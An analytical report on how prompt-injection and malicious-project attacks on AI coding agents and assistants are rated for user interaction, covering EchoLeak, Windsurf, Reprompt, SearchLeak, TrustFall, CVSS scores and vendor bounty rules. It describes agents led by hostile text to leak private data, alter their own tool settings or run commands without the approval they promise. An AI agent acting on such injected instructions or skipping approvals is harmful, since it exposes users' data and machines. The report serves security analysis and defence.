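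The wording is stricter about what happens after the start. A chain counts as zero-click only if the agent reaches the harm without any further human act, including an approval. The team reports these chains among its findings on ways around human review, the weakness it exploited most consistently. The label is useful for assessing an agent whose safety depends on approval dialogs, but it doesn't translate directly into a CVSS value, because an agent that a user starts for each task can meet the team's description and still need Passive interaction.

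The team says only that the chains occurred in "several engagements" and gives them no severity scores. Its wording suggests how Microsoft's testers use the term, but Microsoft has not made that usage a rule for rating reported flaws.

### Windsurf and other coding tools

Among people who test coding agents, "zero-click" can mean only that no approval dialog appeared. *Windsurf MCP Integration*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes an example in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. While reviewing source code that contained hostile text, the agent copied a message from a private Slack channel to a public one. The post calls this zero-click because it happened without user confirmation, although the agent was doing a code review, which is an ordinary use of a coding tool.

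The best-known zero-click claim about Windsurf comes from the security vendor OX Security. In April 2026, it published a set of flaws connected with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic maintains and developers use to connect AI models to outside tools. According to OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the affected coding tools included Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI, and Windsurf was the only one in which exploitation "required zero user interaction". OX reports that Anthropic confirmed that the protocol's behaviour is intended and considers developers responsible for checking what they pass to it.

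OX Security does not apply the zero-click label consistently. The same page lists zero-click prompt injection in both Windsurf and Cursor, and the firm's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes it as verified in both. OX may mean that hostile text could enter Cursor without a click but that running the attacker's commands there took a further action, though it doesn't explain the difference. Lakera, another security firm, separately claims a zero-click attack on Cursor that uses a document an attacker can share with the victim without any notification. At most, then, Windsurf was the only zero-click case in OX's own tests of these flaws.

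The public record for the Windsurf flaw, CVE-2026-30615 (reproduced in GCVE, 2026), describes an attack that begins when Windsurf processes web content from an attacker. The agent then changes its own tool settings, and the attacker's commands run on the developer's computer "without further user interaction". The word "further" allows for an earlier user action, such as asking Windsurf to read the page. The record does not establish whether the developer did this or Windsurf came across the content during other work, so the case could be either pointing or retrieval.

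CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the flaw at 8.0 and set user interaction to None, which matches OX's label. The rest of its vector describes a local attack of low complexity that needs no privileges and does no damage beyond the vulnerable component, with a low impact on confidentiality and a high impact on integrity and availability. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same score and rates the flaw High. A version 4.0 score is still pending.

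Two other parts of CISA's assessment fit less well with a User Interaction score of None. CISA scored the attack vector as Local, which FIRST defines as covering attackers who already have access to the machine and those who rely on another person to do something, such as open a malicious document. The record attributes the attack to "remote attackers", which points to the second kind, and a flaw that relies on another person should score Required. CISA also marked the flaw as not automatable, although an exploit that needs nobody's help should be easier than most to automate. Both entries would make sense if someone had to bring the attacker's content to Windsurf, which would be a user interaction that the vector omits.

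OX calls the flaw Critical, a level above the official rating. The version 3.1 formula gives these scores if the attack vector and user interaction change and everything else in CISA's vector stays the same:

| Attack vector | No interaction | Interaction required |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 9.4, Critical | 8.3, High |
| Local | 8.0, High | 7.3, High |

CISA rated the attack vector Local, which lowers the score by 1.4 points to 8.0. Requiring user interaction would have lowered it by another 0.7. OX and CISA can therefore agree that the flaw needs no user interaction and still assign it different severity levels. An analyst who rated the attack vector Network would reach Critical only if they also accepted that no interaction was needed.

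### Disclosures in the second half of 2026

In December 2026, the researchers who found EchoLeak published new work on Copilot. They were then at Cato Networks, which had acquired Aim in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attack chains as zero-click. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the victim did not have to open the attacker's email, click a link or approve an action. The attack took effect when Copilot processed the email "as part of a normal request". It again relied on retrieval, and the team used "zero-click" in the same sense as in 2025.

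The three chains differed in how the data got out. In one, it left when Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched an image. In another, Copilot created a document, and Microsoft's background systems sent the data out while processing the document. The last used the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. In the document and code chains, Microsoft's systems sent the data, so unlike in EchoLeak, the theft didn't depend on the victim's browser displaying an answer. In those cases, the argument for Passive interaction rests entirely on the victim's original request.

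Microsoft patched the code-environment flaw, CVE-2026-78501, on 17 September and the other two in November. At the time of the disclosure, only CVE-2026-78501 had a full public record, in which Microsoft scored it 8.6, or High. EchoLeak had been rated Critical, though the same team called both attacks zero-click. The vector suggested for EchoLeak also gives 8.6 if the integrity impact is changed from low to none, so the lower score may not reflect a change in how Microsoft assessed user interaction. Cato knew of no customers affected by the attacks.

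Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) extends the zero-click label to attacks that require the user to direct the assistant to a web page. The security firm found that a user who asked xAI's assistant Grok to summarise a hostile page could have her chat data leaked "with no click or warning". It reported the flaw to xAI in June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August.

Asking Copilot to summarise a page is as ordinary as asking it any other question, and nothing the user sees identifies the page as hostile. But she chose the page, and Ravia had described EchoLeak as new because it differed from attacks of this kind. Under CVSS 4.0, asking for a summary of a page she was already reading would fit Passive user interaction. If the attacker had sent her a link to the page, her interaction would be closer to Active, because she would have followed the link and then asked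 for a summary. SearchLeak required less than this of its victims, and researchers called it a one-click attack.

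## What lies between zero clicks and approving a command?

Some attacks require more than ordinary use but less than approving a command. The victim may have to follow a link, open a project or accept a trust dialog. In each case she interacts with something the attacker has prepared, without being shown the harmful action itself.

### One click on a link

Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's consumer assistant Copilot Personal, began when the victim clicked a link to the genuine Copilot website. The security firm Varonis explains in *Reprompt* that the link contained a request, which Copilot carried out when the page opened, as though the victim had typed it. The attacker's server then sent Copilot further requests, each based on the previous answer. Closing the chat didn't stop this, because the victim's session stayed valid. According to iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data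 stealing attack*, the attacker could obtain the victim's name, location, file history and past conversations.

Varonis contrasts Reprompt with EchoLeak because Reprompt's victim never has to type anything. Each attack needs one act from the victim, a question in EchoLeak and a click in Reprompt. But they belong at different steps because the Reprompt victim follows a link the attacker sent, while the EchoLeak victim's question has nothing to do with the attacker.

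Red Hot Cyber reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and that Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026. According to iTnews, the flaw has no CVE, so it has no official score to compare with others.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that used the same kind of link against the version of Copilot that searches a company's data. One click made Copilot search the victim's mail, calendar and files, and what it found was sent out while the answer was still appearing on the screen. The stolen data could include security codes sent by email, which might let the attacker into other accounts. The victim might see Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then an odd answer, but by then the data had gone. Commenting on CoSnitch, a later Varonis finding about Copilot, United Nations University likens the damage from one such click to that of an account takeover.

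The link led to a real microsoft.com address, so the usual advice about suspicious links would not have helped much. Varonis advises users to watch for long, encoded text in links to Microsoft services, but few people are likely to check for it. Even so, following the attacker's link is closer to Active than to Passive interaction.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak Critical but gives it a CVSS 3.1 score of 6.5, which is Medium, with user interaction set to Required. Under Microsoft's own table for AI systems, an attack that needs a click would be Important. The company may have used another table or its own discretion, but it published no explanation. It also rated EchoLeak, which needed no click, Critical, so the click made no difference to the label.

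The required click lowered SearchLeak's CVSS score, though by less than a comparison with EchoLeak's 9.3 suggests. Without the click, SearchLeak would have scored 7.5. The remaining 1.8-point gap comes from how Microsoft scored the damage.

That is the score in the US National Vulnerability Database. NIST, which runs the database, gives the reason in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/09/2026* (2026). Its analysts agreed with Microsoft on seven of the eight metrics but changed user interaction to None, with the comment "User Interaction not identified". Microsoft's public description doesn't mention a link or a click, and NIST made the comparison six days before Varonis published its account. The analysts probably chose None because they had no public evidence that the attack needed a click, not because they disputed that a click is user interaction.

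NIST's comparison lists 40 Microsoft vulnerabilities that the two organisations scored differently on at least one metric. Microsoft had marked 15 of them as requiring user interaction, and NIST changed eight of those to None, each with the same comment. It changed no scores from None to Required. When a database gives None and the vendor gives Required, the cause may be a terse advisory rather than a different view of what counts as interaction.

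### Opening a stranger's project

Developers routinely clone projects (download a copy of all the files) to try out a tool, follow a tutorial or check a change that an outside contributor has proposed. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) points out that an attacker can use any of these occasions. An attacker who compromises one employee's account can also put hostile files in a company's internal project, where colleagues have even less reason to be suspicious.

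Reading unfamiliar source code used to be fairly safe as long as the developer didn't run it. Coding agents make it less safe because they load settings from the project when they start, and some of those settings run commands. The feature is meant to give everyone on a team the same tools without manual setup. But Donenfeld and Vanunu write that developers tend to see settings files as information about the project, not as code, so reviewers rarely examine them as closely.

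CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Claude Code, shows how official scorers classify opening a project. According to the public record, MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the attack requires a user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. The record lists user interaction as Passive and the CVSS 4.0 score as 8.7 (High).

Passive is the better value when the harm follows directly from opening the project. The developer deliberately downloads the attacker's project and starts an agent in it, which is an argument for Active. But FIRST's definition of Active refers to a conscious interaction with the attacker's payload, and she doesn't know that a settings file in the project will start a program. She also hasn't overridden any protection. The choice has little effect on the score, because CVSS 4.0 puts this flaw in the same severity set either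 way.

### What four trust dialogs told the user

A trust dialog adds a question between opening the project and running its contents. *TrustFall*, a report by Utevsky that Adversa AI published in May 2026, examined this dialog in four terminal coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

In all four, a project's own settings could make the agent start MCP servers, which are helper programs that connect an agent to outside tools, as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. Utevsky, who studied Claude Code most closely, found that these programs ran with the developer's full permissions and outside any sandbox, so they could read stored credentials and the source code of other projects on the machine. The main attack worked without involving the language model, so it did not rely on prompt injection.

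Acceptance had this effect in every tool, but the dialogs differed in how well they prepared the user for it.

| Agent | What the dialog told the user | Default answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General question about trusting the project, with no mention of MCP servers | Yes, I trust this folder |
| Gemini CLI | Warning about MCP servers, with each server listed by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Warning about MCP servers, without a list | Trust |
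| Copilot CLI | General question about trusting the folder, with no mention of MCP servers | Yes |

All four defaulted to acceptance, so pressing Enter was enough. Gemini CLI gave the most information, and a developer who saw an unexpected server in its list could stop there. But a server's name is limited evidence, because the attacker chooses it and can make a hostile server look like a common programming tool.

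Before version 2.1, according to Utevsky, Claude Code's dialog included a warning that the project's MCP settings could run code and an option to trust the folder while leaving the MCP servers off. The later dialog has neither. It shows the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

### Why CVE-2025-59536 got a CVE and TrustFall did not

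Anthropic declined the TrustFall report as outside its threat model. Its security team told Utevsky that the trust dialog is the security boundary for everything a project configures, so a user who accepts it consents to the whole configuration, including the settings that start MCP servers.

Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but he objects that users aren't told what they are consenting to. He compared the other three agents only after Anthropic had replied, and he treated the behaviour as an industry convention rather than a separate bug to report to each vendor. The TrustFall report therefore contains no reply from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

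CVE-2025-59536 involved the same settings and could do the same damage. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested it in 2025 with a harmless calculator program as the payload, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they could read the question. Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), describes a bug that let a project's code run "before the user accepted the startup trust dialog". Anthropic fixed it by making the servers wait for the user's answer, but projects could still approve their own servers, which is the behaviour TrustFall describes.

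The difference between the two cases was therefore one of timing. Anthropic has accepted other reports for similar reasons:

- MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another way for a project's code to run before the user accepted the dialog.
- In OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, a project's own settings could make Claude Code skip the dialog.
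- In OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), a hostile project could pass as part of a folder the victim had already trusted.

The two flaws in OSV's entries scored 7.7, one point below CVE-2025-59536. All three have Passive interaction and the same damage values, but the two scored lower because attacks on them require special conditions.

One earlier case does not fit a rule based only on timing. In July 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu reported that Claude Code would run a project's startup commands after the user accepted the dialog. The dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected another question before anything ran, but none appeared. Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), acknowledged that the warning did not properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation. Anthropic also changed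 the wording.

In 2025 Anthropic treated an inadequate explanation as a vulnerability even though the user had accepted the dialog first. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) lists that flaw at 8.7 with Passive interaction, the same as CVE-2025-59536. FIRST gives accepting a prompt as an example of Active interaction, but Passive makes sense if the user couldn't tell from the prompt what she was accepting.

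Anthropic could defend treating TrustFall differently because the 2025 dialog implied that another question would follow, while the current one doesn't and mentions that Claude Code can execute files. Utevsky could reply that being able to execute files is not the same as starting programs immediately, and that the word "here" wrongly suggests that access is limited to the folder. Utevsky's argument is stronger, based on the wording he reproduces. A user who reads the dialog carefully would learn that the agent may run the project's code, but not that accepting starts it immediately or that the code can reach her other projects.

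### Consent to a place and consent to an act

A user who accepts an approval dialog consents to an act described to her beforehand, whereas a user who accepts a trust dialog trusts a folder, and the agent treats that consent as covering many later acts. In TrustFall, once the user accepted the trust dialog, the hostile server started without further confirmation. Claude Code showed its ordinary prompt, with no sign that another program was running.

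The user answers a question about one folder, but the server can read files elsewhere on her computer and open network connections. Her answer may also cover files that did not exist when she gave it. Utevsky mentions SymJack, another Adversa finding, in which the hostile settings appeared only after the user had trusted the folder, so inspecting every file beforehand would not have revealed them.

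There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's approach. A developer who trusts a project often goes on to build and test it, which runs its code with her permissions anyway. Utevsky himself traces the approach to an older convention among programmers that opening a project meant consenting to whatever commands it ran. Requiring separate approval for every helper program could also make users pay less attention to each prompt.

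This argument is weaker for a developer who opens a project to decide whether to trust it. She may want the agent to review the code before she runs it, but the trust dialog makes her say whether she trusts the project before the agent can help her investigate. The older Claude Code dialog suited her better because she could accept the folder and leave the MCP servers off.

Utevsky recommends a separate dialog for MCP servers, with refusal as the default. Claude Code already shows a red warning of this kind when a project tries to turn off approval for the agent's own tools. Utevsky considers MCP servers more dangerous because they can run an attacker's program without any decision by the model. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that extra protection on one does not imply that the other lacks a boundary. That is a fair reply to the charge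 of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain how the user would know what she has accepted.

### Counting the steps in a chain

Researchers don't agree on where to start counting a victim's actions. Utevsky calls TrustFall a one-click attack because the victim presses Enter once, but the victim must first clone the project and start the agent. Varonis uses the same label for SearchLeak, which requires only a click. A reader comparing the labels would think the two attacks require the same amount of user interaction.

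A more consistent method is to list every act the victim must perform before the harm occurs and classify the chain by the most deliberate one. In CVE-2025-59536, accepting the trust dialog would not count, because the hostile program was already running by then. If the attacker has several possible routes, the analyst should compare the most deliberate act in each and use the route where that act is least deliberate, since the attacker can choose that route too.

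| Case | Acts required before the harm | Most deliberate act | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Click a link | Clicking the link | No CVE |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Clicking the link | Critical from Microsoft, with a score of 6.5; 7.5 from the US database |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Clone a project, start the agent | Opening the project | 8.7, High |
| Unclear warning in 2025 | Clone a project, start the agent, accept the dialog | Accepting the trust dialog | 8.7, High |
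| TrustFall | Clone a project, start the agent, accept the dialog | Accepting the trust dialog | None; Anthropic declined the report |

The most deliberate act an attack requires matters more than the number of acts, because each act protects users only to the extent that they might refuse it. Suppose one attack needs five routine clicks, and 95% of users would make each one. If the clicks are independent, the attack succeeds against 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of users. Another attack needs a single approval, but the dialog describes the danger clearly and only 30% of users accept. It would take 24 routine clicks to provide as much protection as that one approval. These percentages are invented, but the comparison holds whenever people perform one act almost automatically and think about the other.

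CVSS and Microsoft's table don't count acts either. Counting can still be useful when the most deliberate act is the same in two chains, because each additional act gives the victim another chance to stop.

How deliberate an act is depends on what the user knew as well as the type of dialog. Utevsky says developers click through general trust prompts dozens of times a week. If nearly all of them accept without reading, the dialog offers little more protection than requiring the user to open the project. A dialog that listed the programs about to start and defaulted to refusal would require a more deliberate decision, even though accepting it might also take only one or two keystrokes.

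## Is it a vulnerability if the user approved the command?

Accepting an approval dialog is the most deliberate of the five decisions, because the user agrees to the harmful act itself. Vendors tend to hold the user responsible for the result, even if hostile text led the agent to propose the command. GitHub states this principle, "Copilot proposes; you decide," in its rules for reports about Copilot, its coding assistant.

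These rules come from GitHub's bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Bounty rules are often the most detailed public account of what a vendor accepts as a security problem. But they are mainly meant to define what the vendor will pay for, so a flaw can be real even if the rules exclude it.

### What the rules accept

If Copilot describes a change to a project and the user accepts it or runs the result, GitHub attributes the outcome to the user's decision. This applies to build files, configuration and scripts, including changes that do harm only when the user later builds the project. If hostile text influenced the suggestion, GitHub classes the report as prompt injection, which earns no reward by itself. To qualify, the researcher has to show that the change took effect "without the confirmation that step normally requires".

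The confirmation can be a code review instead of a dialog. GitHub also offers a coding agent that works on an assigned task by itself and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change for a person to review. A report qualifies if the agent's changes reached a protected part of the project without the required review, but not if the agent only proposed insecure code.

In its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic welcomes reports of commands that get past Claude Code's permission dialog, but warns that it is working on a general fix and will probably close such reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. The policy has no general rule about commands the user approved, although it makes users responsible for the consequences of a mode that accepts edits automatically. It also excludes social engineering, meaning attacks that work by deceiving people. Anthropic could apply that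 exclusion to an attack that depends on persuading the user to approve a command, but the policy doesn't specify whether it would.

Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks that change a victim's account or data and those that leak sensitive information "without user approval". Google excludes prompt injection by itself and other problems that concern only a model's output, but an injection that does real harm can qualify. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends the attacker a summary of the victim's email. Under earlier criteria, Google (2023) accepted injections "invisible to victims" that changed their accounts. Both wordings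 cover an attack that the user never gets to approve, but they leave unclear whether an attack qualifies if the user approved it because a dialog misled her.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older security bounty. It covers hostile text that takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's information, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The programme also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's announcement has no rule on user approval, so it is unclear whether an attack that works only after the user accepts a dialog would qualify.

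Cursor holds customers responsible for more. *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* describes a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which projects, outside content, MCP servers and tools to let into their environment. Cursor says that problems that depend on malicious material already in that environment generally fall outside its bounty. The statement makes no exception for an agent that acts on such material without asking the user.

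| Vendor | What a report generally has to show | How the user's decision counts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A change that took effect without its normal confirmation, or another concrete security impact | An accepted change is the user's decision |
| Anthropic | A working demonstration; skipped permission dialogs count but are likely duplicates | No general rule on approved commands |
| Google, as reported by SecurityWeek | Harm such as altered accounts or leaked data | Leaks count if the user did not approve them |
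| OpenAI, safety bounty | An agent hijacked into causing harm in at least half of attempts | No stated rule |
| Cursor | A flaw that doesn't depend on malicious material in the project or the agent's context | The customer is responsible for choosing what the agent works with |

### Skipped and granted approvals

GitHub's rule rests on the product's guarantee that an agent designed to ask before running commands won't run any until the user agrees. Running a command without asking breaks that guarantee, however harmless the command or careful the user. If the agent asks and she accepts, the product has met the guarantee, even if she later regrets her answer.

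Three flaws from 2025 show approvals that agents skipped:

- CVE-2025-54795 affected Claude Code, which should have asked for confirmation before running an untrusted command but could run one without asking.
- CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot, which could run commands without the confirmation that the user should have seen.
- CVE-2025-54135 affected Cursor, which gave users the chance to reject edits proposed by the agent. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, a change to the program's tool settings could take effect before the user was able to reject it.

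The user had no chance to refuse in any of these cases, so whether she should have known better is not at issue. A missing dialog is also easy to test for, because a researcher can show that it didn't appear and the vendor can repeat the test. A dispute about an approved command, by contrast, quickly becomes a dispute about what the user understood.

However, a missing dialog is a flaw only where the vendor promised one. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that by default the agent needs approval to run terminal commands, change configuration files or use a tool supplied by an MCP server, but can edit ordinary project files without asking. Cursor warns that if the developer's software reloads files automatically, these edits may run before the developer reviews them. A harmful edit to an ordinary file could therefore do as much damage as a harmful command without breaking the vendor's promise.

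Whether a report counts as a vulnerability also depends on who promised the safeguard. GitHub runs an MCP server that gives agents access to a user's projects, and labels some of the server's tools as read-only. It describes these labels as advice to the connected program, not a control that it enforces. If hostile text leads an agent to use one of those tools, GitHub treats the report as ordinary prompt injection. The server is at fault only if it returns data or performs an action that the user's credentials should not allow. If an agent skips a dialog because a tool is labeled read-only, the developer would have to report that to the agent's maker.

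CVSS gives much less weight than GitHub does to whether the user approved a command or the agent skipped the approval dialog. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review a downloaded project, and hostile text in the project leads it to run a harmful command. In CVSS 4.0, user interaction is Passive if the agent skips the dialog and Active if the developer has to approve the command, but the scores barely differ. In version 3.1, an analyst who counts her request for a review as user interaction would mark both cases Required and give them the same score. The scores would differ substantially only if the analyst didn't count that request.

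Under GitHub's rule, the same difference determines whether the report qualifies at all. The vendor normally decides this before anyone calculates a score, and a report it rejects may never receive one. This may be the most important effect of an approval dialog on published ratings.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft told Checkmarx

Anthropic and Microsoft both declined reports that the security firm Checkmarx submitted in 2025 about misleading approval dialogs, according to the firm's own account, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*. Anthropic received two reports about Claude Code in late August, acknowledged both, classified them as "Informative" and placed them outside its threat model. Checkmarx's timeline includes no fuller explanation. Anthropic may have reasoned as it did in 2026, when it declined the TrustFall report, arguing that a user who accepts a dialog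 consents to what follows.

The other report concerned Microsoft's Copilot Chat extension for the code editor VS Code. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November 2025, twenty days after receiving it, and explained why in a letter that Checkmarx published. Microsoft found that the behaviour "requires multiple non-default user actions", did not occur reliably in different environments and came with warnings meant to reduce the risk. It also assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. It nevertheless called the report a thoughtful observation and passed it to its engineers to look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

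Microsoft had a good case for declining this report. Checkmarx acknowledges that what it demonstrated in Copilot Chat added no risk in that form, and was concerned about what a variation might do. But most of Microsoft's reasons only support giving the flaw a low severity. A flaw is harder to exploit when the user must do more or the attack works less reliably. Either one lowers its CVSS score, but it still counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft's own severity table for AI systems lists attacks that need "one or more clicks" as Important.

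The argument about trusted code instead concerns whether there is a flaw at all. If users have agreed to run whatever is in the project, running it is not a failure of the product. The letter cites Microsoft's severity classification to support this assumption, so it is hard to tell whether Microsoft thought there was no flaw or only a minor one.

### Whether the rule shifts responsibility to the user

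Critics can object that this rule always lets a vendor blame the user for accepting, even though the vendor decides which actions need approval and what the dialog says. Vendors also present approval as a defence against prompt injection. Checkmarx quotes Google's description of it as "a final safeguard" against unintended actions after an injection has succeeded. It seems inconsistent to offer the dialog as protection from hostile text and then, when that text gets past it, say the user made her own decision.

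The reply is that an agent that can run commands must let its owner authorise them. Developers delete folders, install software and send files to outside servers every day, and the same command may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. The agent can't always tell which, so it asks the user, who is most likely to know. If every approved command that turned out badly were a vulnerability, the vendor could fix it only by refusing commands that users legitimately want. Checkmarx, though critical of both vendors, calls it "understandable and reasonable" that asking users to take part in decisions places some responsibility on them.

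The reply that the user approved the command is convincing when the dialog showed the user what would happen. It fails when the dialog misdescribed the action, because the user never authorised what the agent did. It also fails when the user was never asked to approve the action, and Cursor has declined two reports of that kind.

The security firm Mindgard found that a malicious program in a project folder could run when a Windows user opened the folder in Cursor. According to The Stack's *Cursor says seven month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*, the researchers said that Cursor had left the flaw unpatched for seven months. Cursor apologised for not replying sooner but maintained that the report was out of scope because the attack relied on a malicious file already in the project. The company added that the attack worked only on Windows and required a file with a particular name.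 In August 2026, Cursor changed the editor so that the planted program no longer ran.

Cursor says customers who work with potentially hostile projects can turn on Workspace Trust, which opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. But Cursor's *Agent Security* states that this control is off by default and that restricted mode breaks the AI features. It recommends using a basic text editor for untrusted projects instead. A customer who follows this advice avoids the attack by not using the product for what she bought it to do, so the advice is a weak basis for holding her responsible for the risk.

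The other report concerned Cursor's command-line agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes how a downloaded project could run commands before the user had said whether she trusted it, and outside the sandbox even if she had turned it on. Manifold Security, another security firm, reported this on 20 July 2026. Three days later, Cursor released a version that waited for the trust dialog. It then closed the report as informative, a label for findings without security impact. According to Manifold, Cursor's reasons were that the user had to clone or open the attacker's project and that Manifold had not demonstrated a way around Workspace Trust.

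Manifold replied that cloning projects is what people use the product for. It also pointed to an earlier Cursor flaw that let a hostile project start an attacker's program. That flaw also required the user to open the project, but it received a CVE (CVE-2025-64109) and a score of 8.8 (High). Anthropic accepted a very similar flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536, because code ran before the user had answered the trust dialog. Manifold has the better argument if the product is judged by what it promises, and Cursor's change is hard to explain unless the dialog should have come first.

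The objection is therefore stronger against Cursor's rule than against GitHub's. GitHub holds users responsible for an action they approved, but leaves the vendor responsible for asking them. Cursor holds users responsible for bringing the material into the project, though they may not have read it. Taken literally, Cursor's rule would exclude almost every indirect prompt injection, since all of them depend on hostile content reaching the agent. But Cursor says only that such problems "generally" fall outside its bounty, so it can still accept some.

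GitHub's rule can still be hard on users. A developer who accepts a long change to a build script has had the chance to read it, but the harm may come days later, when she runs the script for another reason. GitHub would say that she chose both to accept the change and to run the script. This is defensible if she was shown the change, although she would have had to understand the code to know what she was agreeing to.

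### Flaw, severity and reward

Arguments about approved commands often run together three questions:

- Is it a flaw? This depends on whether the product let an attacker do something that it was supposed to prevent.
- How severe is it? This depends on the damage and on how easily an attacker can cause it, including what the user has to do.
- Does it earn a reward? This depends on the rules of whoever is paying, and on whether somebody else reported it first.

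A real flaw does not always earn a bounty. Under Anthropic's policy, a researcher may prove that Claude Code skipped its dialog and receive no money because the planned fix already covers the case. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Google has similarly excluded some flaws in Antigravity, its code editor with a built-in agent, from rewards. Willison (2025) notes that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the editor's browser agent as "known issues", making them ineligible for rewards while the company worked on fixes. According to CyberScoop, Google did pay for another Antigravity flaw, which the security firm Pillar Security reported on 6 January 2026 and Google patched on 28 February.

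Vendors may also reward reports of problems they don't consider vulnerabilities. OpenAI accepts reports to its safety bounty "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Its separate policy on assigning CVEs covers technical flaws that could compromise OpenAI's systems, software or data, and excludes problems with a model's behaviour. A researcher who hijacks an agent might therefore be paid even if the finding doesn't receive a CVE. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. This could apply to a report about a dialog that works as designed but gives users too little information.

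Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage because the product lacks sufficient guardrails. The risk is often inherent to a useful feature, so Google adds protections and leaves the feature in place, whereas it would fix a security vulnerability. An approval dialog that people accept without understanding fits this description quite well. A vendor that uses this category can admit that the dialog causes harm without claiming that users should never be able to approve a command.

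Reward size is an unreliable guide to severity. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 for a similar attack through a less prominent product, though the victim may lose just as much in either case. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 through its safety bounty, according to SecurityWeek, and up to $100,000 through its security bounty, according to DIGIT. Which OpenAI programme handles a report can therefore matter more to the researcher than the damage she has demonstrated.

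Some bounty programmes, such as Mozilla's 0DIN, pay for flaws in other companies' products. 0DIN offers $5,000 to $15,000 for getting an app to run unauthorised commands or code, and its list of apps includes Cursor, Windsurf and Microsoft's Copilot. A researcher whose report Cursor has rejected could submit it there. But a command that the user approved is arguably authorised, so it is unclear whether it would qualify.

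Customers mostly need to know whether to update. Cursor fixed the flaw that Manifold reported but published no advisory, and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Cursor's July changelog omits the new version. Manifold objected that people still running an affected version find out about the flaw through an advisory. The updated agent asks whether the user trusts the project before running its commands, but Manifold says it still runs them outside the sandbox.

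## When is an approval dialog a real defence?

GitHub's rule makes the user responsible for an action she approved. That is fair only if the approval dialog gave her a real chance to stop it, which depends on both how the program works and how people respond to requests.

### Seven conditions

No standards body has issued a test for approval dialogs, but combining researchers' and vendors' requirements gives seven conditions. In the examples, an agent tidying a developer's project proposes to delete a folder.

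1. The dialog comes before the action. If the agent deletes the folder and then asks whether that was all right, her answer changes nothing.
2. Ordinary program code enforces the dialog. The program that carries out the agent's requests holds the deletion back until she answers. Telling the model to ask first isn't enough, because the model may not do it.
3. The dialog shows the whole action and its real target. "Clean up old files?" doesn't tell her which folder, or that the folder is on a server her whole team uses.
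4. The program runs exactly what she approved. Permission to delete one folder doesn't cover the folder next to it.
5. She can understand the request. A long command full of abbreviations may be complete and accurate and still mean nothing to her.
6. Refusing is easy. She can say no with one key, and the agent gets on with the rest of the work.
7. Requests are rare enough for her to read them. She is more likely to notice the shared server in the second request of the day than in the eightieth.

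A researcher can check the first four by testing the program, but checking the other three requires evidence about how users behave.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms have independently adopted similar rules. Their agents can pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information about it, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, reject or edit the proposed action.

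### Where products miss the first four

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks about an irreversible action it has already taken. Cursor had this flaw when it applied a settings change before the user could reject it.

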